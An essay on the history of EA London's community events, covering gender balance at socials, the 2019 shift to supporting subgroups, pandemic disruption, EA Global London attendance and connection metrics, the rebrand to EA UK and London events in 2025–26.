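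The imbalance was much greater at socials. Over the whole period, women made up 35% of attendances there and 49% at other events. The pub doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the proportions were similar at picnics, hikes, restaurant meals and Disney films. But these figures count attendances rather than individual people, so a few men who came every month could considerably lower women's share, and according to the study there was such a group of regulars. Women may have stopped coming because the socials were mostly male, or the socials may have been mostly male because fewer women became regulars, or both.

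One reader asked whether women were more likely to return if their first event had a more even gender balance. Nash found no sign of this. The first events of women who came only once were on average 49% female, compared with 45% for women who returned. This test is weaker than it looks because socials had fewer women and newcomers to socials were more likely to return, so the women who returned may simply have been more likely to start at a social. A fairer test would compare women whose first events were of the same kind but had different gender balances.

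Another commenter took a commercial view of the figures and argued that EA London should put more of its effort into attracting men, because they were no harder to attract and more likely to stay. The repeat-attendance measure also favours men, since in these records each man who came at least once added about 1.4 repeat attendances on average, compared with about 1.1 for each woman. Someone replied that focusing on men was short-sighted, because a movement that got used to appealing mainly to men would lose talented women and might find it hard to win them back.

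The 2018 focus groups with the most frequent attendees were meant to explain the gap. The member who ran them, one of the three women taking part, suspected that attending events had greater downsides or smaller benefits for women than for men.

The men and women gave much the same reasons for coming. They wanted to learn, they liked the company of people who shared their values, and some had found career help. One said that without the wider community "I would not have the job that I have now". Both groups also complained about the time it took and feeling poorly informed. Time mattered more to the women, because an evening with EA London often meant missing something else they would have enjoyed. They disliked meeting people who thought feminism was ridiculous, but said that neither this nor the harassment they had described was a major factor in whether they came.

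These women had kept coming for two years, so they were the wrong people to explain why others had left. They had presumably had better experiences than the women who stopped, or minded the bad ones less. The researcher recognised this and recommended interviewing women who had attended at least three events and then stopped coming. The attendance records included 62 women who had come three times or more, so it should have been possible to find some who had stopped.

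## How the programme changed after 2018: fewer central events, the pandemic and EA Global London

In 2019 EA London stopped trying to draw more people to its events. In its strategy for the year, EA London (2019) committed at least 80% of its activity to one aim: "Coordinate and support people in London interested in effective altruism". This aim was meant for people who already knew about effective altruism, wanted to do good and were open to changing their career or cause. The organisers expected that connecting these people to one another, to jobs and to research would help more of them find better careers and places to donate.

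EA London changed its programme partly because its 2017 socials were crowded and partly because it risked overlooking busy people who never came to events. Other organisations were better at raising awareness, and the London community was now big enough for members to start networks in their own workplaces, which EA London thought would work better than mass outreach by its staff. Introductions had also worked well in 2017, when they accounted for much of the group's contribution to career changes and new projects. Several of the people introduced were thinking of leaving teaching.

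EA London planned to reduce or stop larger public events, skills workshops, retreats, stalls at fairs, pledge drives, mass media work, talks at other organisations and approaches to wealthy people. It kept the monthly socials, the newsletter, one-to-one career conversations and small events for particular professions and causes. It also planned to help members run their own socials, keep a directory of people to make introductions easier, and support the subgroups with publicity and advice.

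### Do people come to learn or to meet?

A commenter on the strategy objected to the cut to skills workshops, arguing that the people EA London most wanted to attract were keen to grow and improve, so events that promised to teach them something were "a key draw". Nash replied that people with experience in a subject should do the teaching, through a proper course or workshop. Nash agreed that a talk or a theme can attract different people, but thought that the best results usually came from the connections they made there, and that designing a workshop just to fill a room was therefore an inefficient way to get people to meet.

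Nash's first point fits EA London's history, since its most productive workshop in 2015 was run by 80,000 Hours. The second is less convincing. A subject gives strangers something to talk about, but it also narrows who comes. The small professional events that EA London kept may have done that job well enough, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Another commenter worried that EA London's measures, which all rewarded standard effective altruist activity, would miss a group of civil servants who informally mentored one another into senior posts. Nash agreed. The group still planned to rely on case studies, which can capture that sort of result if the organiser hears about it.

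CEA, which was now paying for Nash's post, judged its grants in a similar way. For its review of the year, it surveyed 145 members of groups funded by ten of its major 2019 grants (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). It judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism, and rated the group's effect on them as strong in three cases, moderate in 19 and weak in 64. The totals don't show London's results, but they suggest that even paid organisers rarely change people's plans dramatically.

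The new approach depended on having subgroups to support. When Nash last updated *Effective Altruism London Landscape* in 2021, the animal welfare group had 690 members, the software, data and technology group 460, and the finance group 100. Most groups met only now and then, and Nash described EA London's role as "occasional events, but mainly supporting others who want to run events". An organiser in Berlin liked the model but replied that Berlin did not yet have active subgroups for most causes and professions, so its organisers still needed to run some events themselves.

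### The pandemic

Few public records survive of EA London's events between March 2020 and the end of 2021. Nash's 2021 update mentions coworking "2 to 4 times a month pre pandemic", which implies that the coworking had since stopped or become less frequent. It also lists a social group with one to four events a week. Nash didn't specify whether the group met online, outdoors or indoors, and the figure may date from before the pandemic.

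Nash kept writing, and the EA Forum lists a monthly "EA Updates" post, a round-up of news from the wider movement, for every month from March to August 2020, and more in spring 2021. It also lists an introductory talk and social that Paul Edward Dollete advertised in October 2021. The title suggests a return to meeting in person but doesn't confirm it. In April 2022, a post called "How about we don't all get COVID in London?" still drew 34 comments.

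This evidence doesn't establish which events EA London cancelled, which it moved online and which came back first. Worldwide, group leaders told CEA that about 12,300 people came to at least one event in 2020, down from 14,500 in 2019. But attendance rose at the university groups CEA was focusing on, so the total is a poor guide to any one city. A strategy based on newsletters and one-to-one conversations was probably easier to continue during a lockdown than the earlier programme of talks and workshops would have been.

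### EA Global London

CEA's London conference is much better documented. EA Global lasts about three days, and CEA's events team chooses the speakers, runs the production and decides who may attend. Under EA Global's guidance, applicants should have a solid understanding of effective altruism and have taken significant action based on it, such as choosing a job or a thesis topic for its expected impact. CEA sometimes admits people with less commitment whose professional background could help other attendees. It gives no priority by location, so Londoners have no advantage. One approval covers all the EA Global conferences in a year, according to *EA Global 2026*. CEA suggested a donation of £400 for the 2025 conference.

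CEA also supports two kinds of conference run by local organisers. According to its *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, EAGx conferences admit a wider audience, usually from the surrounding region, and EA Summits are one-day introductions for people who are mostly new. Londoners turned down by EA Global in 2026 could try EAGxOxford, planned for that September for the community in the UK and Ireland.

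EA London played a modest part in EA Global London. Its 2019 strategy listed EA Global among the events it would support with marketing, feedback and introductions. But the conference had already moved in the same direction as the local group. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, November 2017* (2017) reported that staff had made that year's London programme more advanced and booked 15-minute conversations with about a third of the attendees, to discuss their plans and introduce them to others. The staff thought these meetings were very valuable, though they had not yet followed up with the people they met.

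The conference has roughly tripled in size since then.

| Year | EA Global London |
|---|---|
| 2017 | A little over 500 people |
| 2018 | Over 1,200 in London and San Francisco combined |
| 2019 | In person |
| 2020 | No London conference; CEA's events moved online |
| 2021 (29–31 October) | About 900 in person and 630 online |
| 2022 (April) | Planned for 800 to 1,000 |
| 2023 (19–21 May) | About 1,500 |
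| 2024 | About 1,400 |
| 2025 (6–8 June) | 1,596 |
| 2026 (29–31 May) | CEA expected a new record |

The 2017 figure is inferred from 253 survey replies, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said came from almost half of those present. The combined total for 2018 comes from CEA's appeal to donors that winter. *EA Global 2023 applications are now open* gives the 2023 dates, and the attendance for 2023 and 2024 comes from CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities*. Before the 2026 conference, a CEA organiser wrote in *David Solar's Quick takes* that it had already received more applications than the previous year's. The next London conference is due on 28–30 May 2027.

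A conference this size can bring together people who would never meet at a London social. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group in Massachusetts, sent eight people that May, and they met staff from the World Bank and several research organisations. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), Angelina Li recalled putting the co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project on a panel in London in 2022. An interviewer from the 80,000 Hours podcast contacted the charity afterwards, and it began to attract much more attention. This success story was hand-picked for an anniversary, but it does give a specific link between the panel and the podcast.

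In *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), Robert Harling, who leads EA Global at CEA, guessed that the 2025 attendees held more than 10,000 meetings. That would be about 12 or 13 per person if most were one-to-one. The 523 people who answered the survey, about a third of attendees, rated their likelihood of recommending the conference at 9.07 out of 10 on average, the highest score EA Global had recorded.

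### What went missing online

CEA evaluates its conferences mainly by asking attendees how many new connections they made, meaning new people they would now feel able to contact, for instance to ask a favour. Attendees at the March 2020 conference, which CEA moved online with less than a month's notice, reported an average of 4.4, compared with 7.2 in San Francisco the year before. EAGxVirtual, a larger online conference later in 2020, averaged 4.9. People liked it about as much as an in-person event, so dissatisfaction doesn't explain why they made fewer connections than at in-person events.

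At the 2021 London conference, people who attended in person made an average of 10.24 new connections, and people who attended online made 2.41. But CEA's organisers had put most of their effort into the venue, and speakers and attendees there were often too busy to talk to anyone online. The organisers believed that a fully virtual conference works better than the online half of a mixed one, and the 2020 figures are consistent with this.

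The survey is also biased, because people who participate more actively in a conference are more likely to fill in the form afterwards. In 2021, only 39% of online attendees filled it in, compared with 74% of in-person attendees. CEA therefore thought its method overstated online connections more than in-person ones. If so, the real gap was even wider.

The number of connections may still be the wrong measure for comparing the formats. CEA's staff saw little difference between them in whether people made at least one important connection, and a single useful contact can matter more than several pleasant ones. A regular attendee made a related complaint about the 2021 conference, which CEA had doubled in size at short notice. Adding junior attendees increases the total number of connections, but experienced people may need more meetings to find a useful one. EA London had much the same problem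 with its big pub socials. CEA agreed that it should find out whether connections led to anything.

Online events also reached people who could not have come to London. EAGxVirtual had attendees from more than 60 countries, and for many it was their first chance to attend an effective altruism event.

### A national name, and a cheap conference in Sheffield

EA London's change of name in 2022 had a similar motive. Nash pointed out in *EA London rebranding to EA UK* that only about 14% of the UK's 67 million people lived in London, Oxford or Cambridge, the three places with paid organisers. Much of the group's work no longer had to be done in person. EA London could already help someone in Leeds or Cardiff, but Nash suspected that people hesitate to contact a group named after a city they don't live in. A national group could also keep in touch with people who moved away, and help people in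 the same town find each other and start a group.

Nash promised that London would still have events and support, but listed the risk that Londoners would get less of both. The opposite risk was that people elsewhere would join and then find that most events were still in London.

EA UK, the national group, approved up to £4,300 for EA North 2025, a one-day conference in Sheffield for 35 people. The organiser, who posts as matthes, spent £1,765. In *12x more cost-effective than EAG* (2025), matthes compared the event's cost per reported new connection with that of the average EA Global conference.

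| | Average EA Global, 2023 | Average EA Global, 2024 | EA North 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attendee | £1,530 | £1,173 | £50 |
| New connections per attendee | 9.72 | 9.05 | 4.56 |
| Cost per connection | £157 | £130 | £11 |

The 12-fold advantage is £130 divided by £11. The organiser called the title "a bit cheeky" and did not want to abolish EA Global, which has to find a huge venue and help some people travel from abroad. The £1,765 includes 30 hours of preparation at £20 an hour, but not work on the day, when the organiser led several sessions and volunteers gave the talks. It also leaves out the time at least five people spent commenting on the budget. Only about half of the 35 attendees answered the survey.

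The advantage over London has probably shrunk, too. Harling put the net cost of the 2025 London conference at around $850 per person, or about £640 at the exchange rate matthes used. If people made nine connections each, as in 2024, each connection cost about £71, six times as much as in Sheffield. CEA had cut the London bill for venue and catering from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024.

A sixfold difference is still large, and it's doubtful that size alone explains it. One person replied that an evening event for about 180 people had cost roughly £45 a head. An organiser from Finland reported that a three-day retreat for 32 people had cost about £12.50 per connection after deducting participants' fees, which is close to the Sheffield figure. EA London had listed retreats among the things to cut, but the Finnish figure is some reason to think a cheap one can be worth running.

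These figures don't show whether a connection made in Sheffield is worth as much as one made at EA Global. The big conference may be the only place to find a funder or a specialist in an unusual field, but the smaller event is better for someone who wants company nearby.

### London events in 2025 and 2026

When the board of Effective Altruism UK (EA UK) looked for a new director in June 2025, it left the events programme open. It wanted someone who would develop and carry out their own strategy. According to EA UK's announcement, the new director, Gergő Gáspár, had only recently moved to London and planned to start by asking people what EA UK should do.

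Other organisers now run many of the regular London events. Alicia of Impact First, another community support organisation, hosted a joint newcomer meetup in 2026, and Gáspár was there to meet people. Impact First's *London Effective Altruism* invited people who had recently discovered effective altruism, or had followed it online for years without meeting anyone. It asked active members, such as those who had been to five or more events, not to come. The organisers planned for five to 20 people, and 24 came.

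This seems a better solution to the old problem with the pub socials than just separating newcomers from veterans, because the hosts also invited experienced guests from 80,000 Hours and Successif, another careers organisation.

Volunteers run the quarterly strategy sprints, which grew out of coworking days that Gemma Paterson had hosted for several years. People come to work on their own plans, often to make one decision about a job, a project or their donations, so the sprints are not a revival of EA London's open strategy meetings. *EA London: Quarterly Strategy Sprint* describes the first session of 2026, which ran from 10:30 to 17:00 in 50-minute blocks with ten-minute breaks. The day also included lunch nearby, an optional workshop on encouraging others to give, and the pub afterwards. An organiser could copy this format easily because it needs a room and a timetable but no speaker.

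The London Effective Giving Community holds a monthly social for people who have pledged part of their income or are thinking about it. The group provides a few conversation prompts and encourages people to bring curious friends. Twenty-three people signed up for one of the 2026 socials.

The evidence of technology meetups is older. Sam Watts advertised one for October 2022, when the software group was meeting every few months. In August 2025 someone posting as prince advertised an AI security hackathon in London, but that was a separate event and doesn't show that the meetups continued.

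With so many organisers, people can easily miss events that would suit them. EA UK found that the different groups' events "often stay siloed", so it revived its dormant page on the events site Luma as a shared calendar called London EA Events. The calendar lists events run by EA UK and others, and any organiser can ask to have an event included. It had at least eight events when it relaunched.

A shared calendar takes few resources to run, but EA UK learns much less from it than it would from running the events. London EA Events showed "2 Going" for EA Global London 2026 because everyone else had registered with CEA. EA UK also has less control over how people behave at events it only advertises. The 2019 strategy had already warned that subgroups might run events people found off-putting, and recommended that EA London monitor who came, how welcoming the events were and how good the conversation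 was.
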